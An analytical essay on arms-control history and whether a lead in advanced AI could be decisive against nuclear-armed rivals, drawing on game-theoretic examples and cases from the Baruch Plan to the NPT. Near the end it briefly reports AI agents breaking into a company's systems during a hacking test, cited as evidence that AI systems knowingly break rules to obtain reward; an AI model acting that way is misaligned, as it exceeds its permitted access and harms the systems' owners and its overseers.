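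A state that fears a fall in its power would also have less reason to attack if it were unsure that the fall was coming. If the loss from war is 1, and the state would keep its half share if the fall did not come, it should attack only if it thinks the chance of the fall is above about 42 per cent. Americans who expected a long atomic monopoly therefore had little reason to hurry into a preventive war.

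A rising state can also make itself safer by limiting its own growth. Fearon interprets an old custom of European diplomacy this way. States that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too, which gave the rivals less reason to attack. Arms control can do the same, but the states then have to decide who will give up weapons first.

### Who has to trust whom?

Suppose a leader and its rival both have weapons and are considering joint control. The rival values joint control at 10, keeping its own arsenal at 6, and being disarmed beside an armed leader at 0. If it has to disarm first, and thinks the leader will follow with probability p, the deal is worth 10p to it. It accepts only if 10p is at least 6, so p must be at least 0.6. The leader has a better arsenal, so it values keeping it at 7, while its other two values are the same as the rival's. If the leader has to disarm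 first, it accepts only if it thinks the rival will follow with a probability of at least 0.7.

Only the side that goes first needs this much trust, because the other can check what has happened before it acts. Whether they can reach an agreement may therefore depend on who goes first. If each side thinks the other is 65 per cent likely to follow, the rival will agree to go first but the leader will not. At 50 per cent, neither will, even though both prefer joint control to keeping their weapons. Baruch's stages put most of the early risk on the Soviet Union, and Gromyko's plan put it on the United States.

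These probabilities depend partly on what the second side would gain by cheating. Suppose the leader values being the only armed state at 12. Once the rival has disarmed, a leader that cares about nothing else will keep its weapons, and a rival that foresees this will set p to zero. The leader's promise is believable only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds 2, perhaps through sanctions or the loss of a large deposit. Patell and Guest point out that such penalties may fail if AI gives a country overwhelming power, because a sum that looks enormous today might then be trivial to that country, and other states might be unable to punish it.

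Fearon illustrates the difficulty with two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate because a victim of cheating can retaliate next time. But a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate, and neither can a state that has lost its independence.

Disarming in small steps can help, because a side that is cheated at one step loses little and can stop disarming. Fearon proved a similar result for territory, which Powell discusses. If each small concession changes the military balance only slightly, the two sides can keep making deals without war, but they may fight if a single concession changes it sharply, as the loss of a mountain pass might.

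The last step of nuclear disarmament may be much riskier than the earlier ones. A state that goes from 50 bombs to 49 is hardly weaker, but giving up its last bomb could be disastrous if its rival has hidden one. The plans of 1946 aimed at zero national bombs, so no sequence of steps could avoid that risk.

A weaker state may therefore refuse even a small concession. In 1939 Stalin demanded several islands in the Gulf of Finland, among other territory, to protect Leningrad. Fearon writes that the Finns were reluctant to agree largely because they expected Stalin to use these gains to demand more. The Soviet Union invaded, and Finland eventually lost more land than Stalin had first asked for.

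Promises from allies, economic benefits and sanctions can change how much trust a state needs. The table varies the rival's side of the example.

| Rival's situation | Joint control | Own arsenal | Disarmed beside an armed leader | Trust needed to go first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 6 | 0 | 60% |
| An ally will protect it if the leader cheats | 10 | 6 | 3 | 43% |
| Successful joint control also brings trade or technology | 15 | 6 | 0 | 40% |
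| Sanctions make an arsenal costly to keep | 10 | 3 | 0 | 30% |
| The armed leader is little threat to it | 10 | 6 | 7 | None |

In the last row, the rival prefers to disarm even if it is certain that the leader never will.

### Hidden weapons and the risks of inspection

The examples so far assume that each side can see what the other is doing. Debs and Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large, rapid shifts in power come from decisions to build weapons, not from economic growth. If such decisions were always visible, the threat of a preventive war would deter them. But a state that can arm in secret may hope to finish before anyone reacts. Its adversary knows this and may attack without firm evidence that the state is arming.

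In the earlier example of states dividing 10 between them, a state with half gets 5. It would get 9 if it armed secretly and succeeded, but 4 if its rival caught it and attacked. Ignoring the cost of the weapons and the time they take to build, the state gains 4 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. The chance of detection must therefore be more than 80 per cent to deter it.

Inspectors could provide that chance, but states use them less often than one would expect. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because an inspector who visits a military base to look for banned missiles may also discover how to attack the base. Inspection has to reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that the inspecting state would rather attack, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

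In the same example, the inspecting state gets 5 if it keeps the agreement and can expect 4 from starting a war it has an even chance of winning. If its inspectors learn enough to raise that chance to 65 per cent, war is worth 5.5 and the state will be tempted to attack. An equal division is therefore stable only if inspectors can catch more than 80 per cent of cheating without raising their own side's chance of victory above 60 per cent. The inspected state could offer its rival a larger share to keep the peace, but the inspected state would then have less to lose by cheating.

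Coe and Vaynman use this trade-off to explain why Iraq obstructed UN inspectors after the Gulf War of 1991, although it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. Inspectors also wanted access to his palaces and to the organisation that hid Iraq's weapons programmes, which was also responsible for his personal security. In recordings captured after the 2003 invasion, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. American officials mostly took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

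Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections, and the United States would not have invaded. The evidence about Saddam's fears is strong, but their conclusion about the war is less convincing. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and entered some of the palaces, but the United States still invaded four months later. Some American officials wanted to remove Saddam whatever the inspectors found.

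The Cold War gives better evidence that the trade-off mattered, because agreements followed when the trade-off became easier to manage. A 1964 American proposal to freeze the number of missiles failed, but by 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite, and they agreed on limits that didn't require inspectors. Mobile missiles were harder to count. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but concluded that it could not accept its own proposal after realising that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to American factories.

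The two sides later settled on narrower inspections, including permanent monitoring of one missile factory in each country. A sensor could tell whether a missile leaving the Soviet factory was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles made there. Soviet leaders had also decided that their armed forces used secrecy more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

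Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in Moscow in 1985 probably helped as well. Political changes inside a country can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). The technical solution may therefore have worked only because the Soviet government had begun to want one.

### Japan and the Washington Naval Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal by the 1980s. Japan was not equal to the United States in 1922, when it agreed to keep a smaller fleet. The Washington Naval Treaty limited the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers, the most powerful warships of the time:

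| Country | Limit in tons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

Japan and the United States already regarded each other as likely enemies, so this case directly challenges the idea that rivals always reject unequal terms. Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage. Its naval planners thought a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be 1.5 times as large as the defender's. At 70 per cent, the American fleet would be only 1.43 times as large as the Japanese one, but at 60 per cent it would be 1.67 times as large. American codebreakers read the Japanese delegation's telegrams and learned that it would accept 60 per cent if necessary.

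In return, Japan got a promise from the United States not to strengthen its bases in the Philippines and Guam, and a similar promise from Britain about Hong Kong. An American fleet would therefore have had few places to repair and refuel near Japan. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that the United States had wanted it to scrap.

Japan could also expect a worse ratio without a treaty. Its navy was taking nearly a third of the government's budget, and the American economy was several times larger than Japan's. Navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led Japan's delegation, believed that Japan could not win a building race with the United States. The Americans also had a reason to agree, because Congress did not want to pay for the planned fleet. They offered to scrap 30 ships, 15 of them still under construction.

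Distance and the limits on bases made inferiority more tolerable to Japan, since a fleet 1.67 times as large in total might not be superior once it had crossed the Pacific. An ally's protection does not explain the decision, because the conference also replaced Japan's 20-year-old British alliance with a much weaker agreement to consult.

Japan also did not have to admit inspectors or rely much on American promises, because battleships took years to build and spies and newspapers could follow the work. In documents that Coe and Vaynman quote, the British Admiralty called inspection of ship numbers and gun sizes "clearly unnecessary". No such agreement followed for armies and air forces, which were harder to count because states could call up reservists and convert civilian aircraft. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would show how few military supplies it had. American officials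 feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

The treaty left the number of cruisers unlimited, so competition moved to these smaller ships. The 1930 London treaty limited them too, but many Japanese officers thought its terms humiliating and dangerous. That November a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who had supported the treaty, and he died the following year. After Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, its government became more hostile to any limits. In December 1934 it gave the two years' notice required to leave the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it left a new naval conference after the other powers refused to grant it equality.

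Japan was then free to build, but so was the United States, which approved an enormous expansion of its fleet in 1940. Japanese planners expected their navy to fall from about 70 per cent of American strength in late 1941 to about 30 per cent in 1944. In Fearon's model, this kind of decline makes preventive war attractive, and an American oil embargo gave Japan another reason to hurry. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The unequal treaty had held Japan to a lower ratio than it wanted, but had also protected it from a race it was likely to lose.

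### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The inequality in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is much greater. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, inspect their nuclear materials. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and all members promise to pursue negotiations on disarmament. The treaty sets no date for the five to disarm, and none has done so. Even so, about 190 states have joined, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

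Many of them gave up little, because they had neither the means nor the wish to build a bomb. West Germany is a better test because it had an advanced nuclear industry and faced a hostile nuclear power. Some of its politicians were furious about the treaty. Former chancellor Konrad Adenauer compared it with the Morgenthau Plan, a wartime American proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry. West Germany signed in 1969 and ratified in 1975.

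As a member of NATO, West Germany could rely on American protection, and American troops and nuclear weapons were stationed on its territory. Both superpowers pressed it to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and refusing would have damaged its efforts to improve relations with Eastern Europe. In the table of payoffs, the alliance made it much less dangerous to be disarmed beside the Soviet Union, so West Germany did not need to believe that the Soviet Union would ever give up its bombs.

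West German companies also feared that inspectors would steal industrial secrets. To reassure countries like West Germany, the United States and Britain offered to open many of their own civilian plants to inspection. The IAEA's standard agreements of the 1970s also limited routine inspections largely to declared materials and agreed points within a plant. Coe and Vaynman suggest an international agency as one remedy for the inspection trade-off, because it can report whether a state is complying without passing on everything it learns. They warn that this works only if both sides trust the agency. The limits on access also made violations harder to detect. Iraq joined the treaty but still ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the country's defeat in 1991.

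India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have let China keep nuclear weapons while India went without. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964. India asked the nuclear powers for guarantees but got nothing it considered reliable. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain promised to seek help from the Security Council for any non-nuclear member of the treaty threatened with nuclear attack, but a permanent member of the Council could veto that help. India tested its first nuclear device in 1974. Pakistan, which feared India, and Israel, which feared its Arab neighbours, also stayed out of the treaty.

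Ukraine accepted unequal terms without an alliance. When it became independent in 1991, it had about 1,900 Soviet strategic warheads on its territory, although Moscow controlled the codes needed to launch them. Under pressure from the United States and Russia, it agreed to give them up in return for aid, fuel for its power stations and assurances that other countries would respect its borders. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state in 1994. Russia, which had given some of these assurances, seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. The assurances did not protect Ukraine, though keeping the warheads might not have either, because it might have struggled to maintain or use them.

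| State and offer | Protection | Side benefits | Pressure to accept | Danger from inequality | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1946 | None | Peaceful atomic energy | Weak | Severe, as Stalin saw it | Refused |
| Japan, 1922 | Lost its British alliance | Limits on nearby bases, lower spending | Likely defeat in a naval race | Moderate | Accepted, left in 1936 |
| West Germany, 1969 | NATO | Nuclear trade | Strong | Low while NATO held | Accepted |
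| India, 1968 | No reliable guarantee | Nuclear trade | Moderate | High, because of China | Refused |
| Ukraine, 1994 | Assurances only | Aid and reactor fuel | Strong | Uncertain at the time | Accepted |

The column on danger fits the refusals best, but it is also the easiest to fill in with hindsight. A historian who knows that West Germany accepted may conclude that it must have felt safe. Some cases have independent evidence, such as the American troops in West Germany and the border war between China and India. Still, five cases are too few to separate the effect of danger from the effects of pressure or side benefits, especially since the states that felt safest often received all three kinds of help.

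The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also weaker evidence about rivalry between leading powers than its membership suggests. The United States and the Soviet Union, the main rivals of the time, had the same rights under it. They drafted much of it together, partly because neither wanted West Germany to have the bomb. Japan's acceptance of unequal terms in 1922 is therefore the stronger counterexample to the usual lesson of the Baruch Plan. Unlike Stalin, Japan could keep a powerful fleet, did not have to admit inspectors and expected to fall further behind if it refused.

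Pressure can make a state accept terms that seem intolerable, but the agreement may last only as long as the pressure. Defeated Germany accepted severe limits on its armed forces in 1919 and had to admit Allied inspectors. Coe and Vaynman report that British and French officials thought the inspections worked. The inspectors left in 1927, and Hitler openly rejected the limits in 1935.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted much longer, partly because many of its members worry more about their neighbours than about the five nuclear powers. Those neighbours have usually made the same promise, so the terms between them are equal. A state that left to build a bomb might prompt its neighbours to build their own. North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, had less reason than most to fear this, because the United States had pressed South Korea to abandon a nuclear weapons programme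 in the 1970s and was still protecting both South Korea and Japan.

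## Would a lead in advanced AI be decisive against nuclear-armed rivals?

A lead in advanced AI would be decisive against a nuclear-armed rival only if the leader could prevent retaliation or limit the damage to a level it would accept. AI might well weaken a rival's ability to retaliate. But the leads seen so far amount to months, and the hardware needed to exploit such a lead would probably take years to build, which would give rivals time to respond.

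### The case for a decisive lead

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made one of the boldest arguments that a lead in AI could be decisive. Amadori and colleagues quote him as saying it is plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI progress suddenly accelerates. He expected the military advantage to hold even against nuclear deterrents. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, he thinks superintelligent AI could use sensors to find an enemy's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. A country that did this to its rivals could dictate terms to the rest of the world.

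*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries in many ways, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecked their power grids, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it from going too far. Only a "strategic monopoly" would be a decisive strategic advantage, because the state could then overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons as well, leaving those rivals at its mercy.

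Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation makes a more concrete case that does not require superintelligence. He argues that disarming a nuclear power has always been physically possible but too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side with the missiles can always outbuild the side with the interceptors. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the engineering and office work in the arms industry and cut the cost of military hardware tenfold. If only one side had such AI, its interceptors might cost $100,000 each while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million.

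This would be hard, by Pimpale's own figures. A tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the price of the missile, so his example needs a hundredfold cut. At two American rocket companies he examines, research and development take 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and overheads another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all that work for nothing, costs would fall by a half to two thirds. To reach even a tenfold cut, the companies would also have to make production 70 to 80 per cent cheaper. Pimpale expects some savings there, because components are expensive partly due to their own research and overheads. A device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

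### Ways around a nuclear deterrent

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed whether AI could help an attacker disarm a rival, block its order to retaliate or shoot down its missiles.

To destroy every weapon, the attacker would have to find submarines and truck-mounted launchers, which, unlike missile silos, can move and hide. AI could narrow the search area because it is good at finding faint patterns in large amounts of data. But the oceans cover well over 100 million square miles, and missing a single submarine could ruin the attack, since it may carry as many as 200 warheads.

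The side hiding its launchers also has cheap countermeasures, such as decoys and netting over roads, and Winter-Levy points out that it does not need equally good AI to use them. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that knowing where a launcher is at one moment is not enough, because it may move before the information reaches a weapon and the weapon reaches the target. However, Horowitz is writing about AI built for specific tasks and deliberately leaves more general systems aside.

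The Cold War shows that a hidden force can become less safe for a time. From the 1960s to the 1980s the United States was sometimes good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic, but it could never find every Soviet weapon at once. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a surprise attack in peacetime would face fewer hidden targets, because Russia and China usually keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and only a few submarines at sea. But a country that feared such an attack could move more launchers out of their garrisons and send more submarines to sea.

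Missile defence is hard to scale up against a large arsenal. The United States has 44 interceptors for defending its territory against long-range missiles, and Pimpale puts the success rate of each at 55 per cent. Winter-Levy mentions discussions in the United States about spending some $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a system that stopped every missile might not be enough, since Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

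An attack on the rival's command network might delay the order to retaliate, but the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the delay ended. Nuclear powers also prepare for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible even if its leaders were dead.

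A leader could also leave its rivals' weapons alone and outgrow their economies, as Forethought describes. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that this would give the leader much power over them ("One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares conflict without nuclear weapons to wrestling, in which size and strength matter most, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The richer side may lose if it cares less about the outcome.

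Nuclear weapons have kept North Korea's government in power but have given it little influence elsewhere. A country with most of the world's output could set the terms of trade, control the best technology and claim resources in space while leaving a few nuclear states alone within their borders. Those states would not be completely dominated, but their remaining independence might be worth little to them. The leading country could also afford to keep building missile interceptors at a cost that would bankrupt a country whose economy was only as large as its rivals'.

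Fearon complains more broadly that whenever someone in this debate proposes a countermeasure, someone else can imagine an AI clever enough to defeat it. If a state disconnects its command network from the internet, for example, the AI might brainwash the officers who run it. Fearon accepts that he would have no answer to an AI that could control people's minds, but he thinks there would then be bigger problems than nuclear weapons. He prefers to ask what even a superintelligence could not do, such as predict a general's coin toss or foresee events that depend on more information than anyone can collect.

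His approach makes the discussion more useful, but analysts can easily overestimate the defender. Countermeasures cost money, and governments sometimes adopt them late. The Soviet navy, for example, took years to quieten its submarines.

### How reliable would an attack have to be?

Suppose a country has 300 warheads, and its attacker has the same chance of stopping each one, on the ground or in flight. Suppose also that the outcomes are independent, so missing one warhead does not make the attacker more likely to miss another.

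| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | About 1 in 5 million |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

The last column shows the chance of stopping all 300 warheads, which is the chance of stopping each one raised to the power of 300. A 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each warhead would be an extraordinary achievement for any weapon system, but it would still leave the attacker with a 22 per cent chance of being hit by exactly one warhead and a 4 per cent chance of being hit by more. To have a 99 per cent chance of stopping them all, the attacker could miss only about one warhead in 30,000.

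The attacker could combine several methods. If a surprise attack destroyed 90 per cent of the warheads and interceptors stopped 95 per cent of the rest, each warhead would have a 0.5 per cent chance of getting through. The chance that none got through would be 22 per cent. A separate set of interceptors that stopped 90 per cent of the remainder would raise that chance to 86 per cent. This is why Pimpale thinks missile defence is essential to the scheme.

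It is also why the cost of interceptors matters so much. If each interceptor had a 55 per cent chance of success, the attacker would have to fire nine at each warhead to have a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping it. If every warhead came with nine indistinguishable decoys, stopping 300 warheads would take 27,000 interceptors. They would cost $270 billion at $10 million each, but $2.7 billion at $100,000 each.

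These calculations assume that each warhead gets through or is stopped independently of the others, which is unrealistic. Suppose the 300 warheads are on three submarines, with 100 on each, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each submarine before it fires. On average 15 warheads still get through, as in the first row of the table. But the chance that none does is now 86 per cent, because the attacker has to succeed only three times. If it misses even one submarine, at least 100 warheads get through. Correlated failures therefore raise both the chance that no warheads get through and the chance that a very large number do.

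Suppose the interceptors normally stop 99.9 per cent of warheads but share a flaw, so that there is a 5 per cent chance that a software error or an unfamiliar decoy makes them all miss. The chance of stopping every warhead falls from 74 to 70 per cent, and the average number that get through rises from 0.3 to about 15. More interceptors of the same design would not help, since they would have the same flaw. Even if the interceptors worked perfectly the rest of the time, the attacker would have a 5 per cent chance of being hit by all 300 warheads.

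Testing could reveal some shared flaws, but an attacker could not rehearse the whole attack. To be 95 per cent confident that an operation fails less than 1 per cent of the time, it would need about 300 successful trials in a row. It could test an interceptor that often, but it could not practise destroying every Russian submarine, launcher and silo at the same time while Russia tried to stop it. Winter-Levy explains that cyberattacks have the same problem. Testing one on a rival's real command network might look like the start of a war, so the attacker would have to practise on a model built from incomplete knowledge of that network.

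AI could improve the simulations, but Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether their predictions were accurate. The defender has some of the same doubts, since it cannot rehearse its retaliation under real attack either, and its systems may contain undetected malware. But this uncertainty discourages an attack more than it encourages one, because the attacker has to be confident that nearly everything will work, while the defender needs only a few of its weapons to survive.

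### How large are the leads, and are they growing?

Pimpale puts the American lead over China in AI at about seven months. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported the same average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In October 2025 it estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about three months behind the best models overall. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, put that gap at four to eight months in December 2025. These estimates use different methods and will soon be out of date, but none of the gaps amounts to several years.

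Individual companies have found it hard to stay ahead. OpenAI's GPT-4 had no clear equal for about a year after its release in March 2023, but since then leading companies have often overtaken each other within months. Pimpale suspects this is partly because researchers change employers and take secrets with them. If governments treated those secrets as a matter of national security, leads might last longer.

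Leads might also grow if AI speeds up its own development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the early stages of this may already be visible, because AI coding agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering. There is also evidence that progress has sped up. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that AI can complete half the time. In January 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of about four months for tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time.

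AI may not have caused the faster progress, since companies also spent far more on chips and staff in these years. People's impressions of how much AI helps them are also unreliable. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, but thought the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown itself is out of date. Even if AI is now speeding up research, the leader would extend its lead only if its rivals' AI helped them less.

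### Why a benchmark gap is not a military gap

Most estimates of a lead in AI compare models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. A country whose models score higher may be better at programming or mathematics but no better at finding submarines. Finding them also takes sensors in the right places and secret information about how the enemy hides them. The number of chips matters too, because a country with ten times as many chips as its rival can run about ten times as many copies of an equally good model. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect a nation's power to depend on its stock of AI chips as well as on the quality of its AI.

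The military gap can also be larger than a benchmark gap suggests, because companies test their best models privately before releasing them, and one government may put AI to military use much faster than another. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

Fearon points out that turning even a brilliant design into a working weapon means setting up factories, organising production and training the armed forces, and that each of these involves thousands of decisions by people who want different things. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly argues that the military advantages of AI with general, human-like abilities are easy to overstate, and that being first would bring smaller gains than many expect.

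AI can shorten only the parts of the process that it does. Suppose an interceptor takes ten years to develop, with six years of design and paperwork and four of building and testing. An AI that did the design and paperwork instantly would cut the total to four years. To go faster, the country would also have to speed up its factories and tests, perhaps with robots.

Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike. A rival that stayed seven months behind would, after seven months, have the AI that the leader started with. It would then have 17 to 53 months to use that AI on countermeasures before the leader was ready. Pimpale replies that the leader's AI would also be improving, so the leader could answer each countermeasure faster than its rival could devise the next. That is plausible if progress is accelerating, because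 the same seven months would then mean a growing gap in ability. But if the rival simply sent more submarines to sea, the leader might need a new constellation of satellites to respond.

Winter-Levy thinks the danger depends on whether AI creates new military advantages faster than other states can adapt. He is most concerned about changes that rivals cannot see. If a country filled the oceans with sensors or put thousands of interceptors into orbit, others would notice and respond. But if its AI suddenly became much better at analysing data the country already collected, its rivals might not know that their submarines had become easier to find. A short lead would be most dangerous in this case because the leader would have little to build, though it would still have to destroy what it found.

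### How much would leaders risk?

Suppose a president learns that an attack has a 74 per cent chance of complete success and that there is a 22 per cent chance the country would lose one city. Experts who agree about these odds may still disagree about whether the president would attack.

According to Winter-Levy, most academic specialists think that a country gains little by destroying many of its rival's nuclear weapons unless it can destroy nearly all of them, because the remaining weapons would still do unbearable damage. The American government has long favoured a different view, known as damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is much better than losing twenty, and that an enemy will take American threats more seriously if it believes the United States could limit its own losses. AI that could destroy 90 per cent of an arsenal would therefore be of great value to the American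 government, even though most academic specialists would see little benefit in it.

Leaders also differ in how many foreign civilians they are willing to kill. Pimpale argues that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce civilian deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. This would make an attack easier to contemplate, especially for an authoritarian government or one already at war.

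Better evidence could settle some of the disagreement. Engineers can learn how much interceptors cost to make and how well sensors detect submarines, although much of this will be secret. The RAND researcher Edward Geist has argued that combining all the sensor data for a disarming strike may be too complex for any computer, however advanced. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. If Geist is right, a leader's willingness to take risks matters less, because the odds of a successful strike will always be poor. If he is wrong, whether an AI lead is enough could depend on how many cities a leader would risk losing.

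Fearon thinks few leaders would deliberately start a nuclear war relying on an untested system, and that the greater danger is a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. But Aschenbrenner and Pimpale do not need to assume that the leading state would attack. Pimpale suggests that it could build its satellites and interceptors openly and let its rival conclude that resistance was hopeless. This would avoid a war if the rival gave in, but the rival's leaders would have to believe that a system never tested in battle would work. They might doubt it and refuse to give in, or attack before it was complete.

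A rival might make either choice even if the system did not work. Rendall and colleagues warn that an unfounded fear of a first strike could still make states quick to fire in a crisis. Horowitz expects nuclear powers to take fewer risks with AI, such as automating their early-warning systems, when they are confident their forces can survive an attack. A country that tried to weaken its rival's confidence might therefore make itself less safe, because the rival could hand more of its nuclear decisions to machines.

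## What does the Baruch episode imply for rivals in advanced AI?

The failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that an AI agreement would be in most danger during the transition, when one side has given something up and the other has not. It does not show that agreement is impossible. The United States and China are more evenly matched in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in atomic weapons, and both already have nuclear deterrents. But AI is changing faster than atomic technology did, and some of it would be harder to inspect.

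### How writers on AI use the plan

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan to help people who may have to govern a technology such as AI. They found that proposals that normally sound naive can become official policy when a technology seems dangerous enough. This may depend on winning over people who care mainly about national power. But such support can be shallow, as it was in Truman's government by mid-1946. Officials also worked with poor information and short-term aims, and the study gives little reason to expect a grand strategy for AI.

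According to ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* (2024), the Baruch Plan failed because countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be best for humanity. ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, recommends building trust first through shared technical standards and outside audits. It models this approach on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which led to the missile limits of 1972. But by then both superpowers had large arsenals and could count each other's missile silos by satellite. Audits might make a later agreement easier, but they would not settle which rival has to stop first.

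Rufo Guerreschi, who leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, wants the United States and China to lead a global treaty inspired by the original plan. His *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence, we Urgently Need a "Baruch Plan for AI"* (2024) suggested that an open assembly of governments could avoid the failure of 1946. Yet procedure was not the main obstacle in 1946. The UN commission backed the American proposals by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union kept building its bomb. An assembly could likewise outvote China without changing what China does.

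Andrea Miotti of ControlAI prefers the example of nuclear non-proliferation. Writing in Persuasion in 2026, he called for countries to ban superintelligence at home and to use sanctions, export controls and intelligence cooperation against anyone else who tried to build it. Such a ban would be more equal than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because nobody has superintelligence yet. As evidence that non-proliferation worked, Miotti points out that no country has since used a nuclear weapon in war. But four countries besides the five the treaty recognises now have nuclear weapons, and a single violation of a ban on superintelligence might defeat its purpose.

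### How far the comparison holds

In 1946 governments controlled atomic technology, so they could in principle hand it over. Private companies now build most advanced AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that these companies may give too little weight to national interests. A government that agreed to limits would have to impose them on some of its largest companies, and its rival might still hold it responsible for whatever those companies did. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private AI laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

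AI is also harder to inspect in some ways. Sensors used under the 1987 missile treaty could identify a banned missile by its neutrons, but Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable measurement can show whether an AI system will do harm. Researchers can study a system's inner workings, but they can't yet reach conclusions that all experts would accept.

Checking how countries use their data centres looks easier. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that this could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. In one scheme, they would install special hardware in data centres and analyse the results in a separate facility that both sides had verified, without exposing private information. This would reduce the risk that inspection helps an attacker. But a rival would also need to know there were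 no secret data centres, much as the United States in 1947 wanted to know there were no secret atomic plants.

The danger was easier to see in 1946, after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the accident risks of AI may seem subtle or fantastic by comparison. There have been some warnings since they wrote. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on the incident as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules to obtain a reward, but a computer intrusion is far less frightening than the destruction of a city.

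Software also spreads more easily than uranium. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as very capable people. They expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement between two countries could gain time but could not last indefinitely by itself. For now, the leading projects need huge numbers of advanced chips, many of which come from Taiwan, so governments still have something physical to control.

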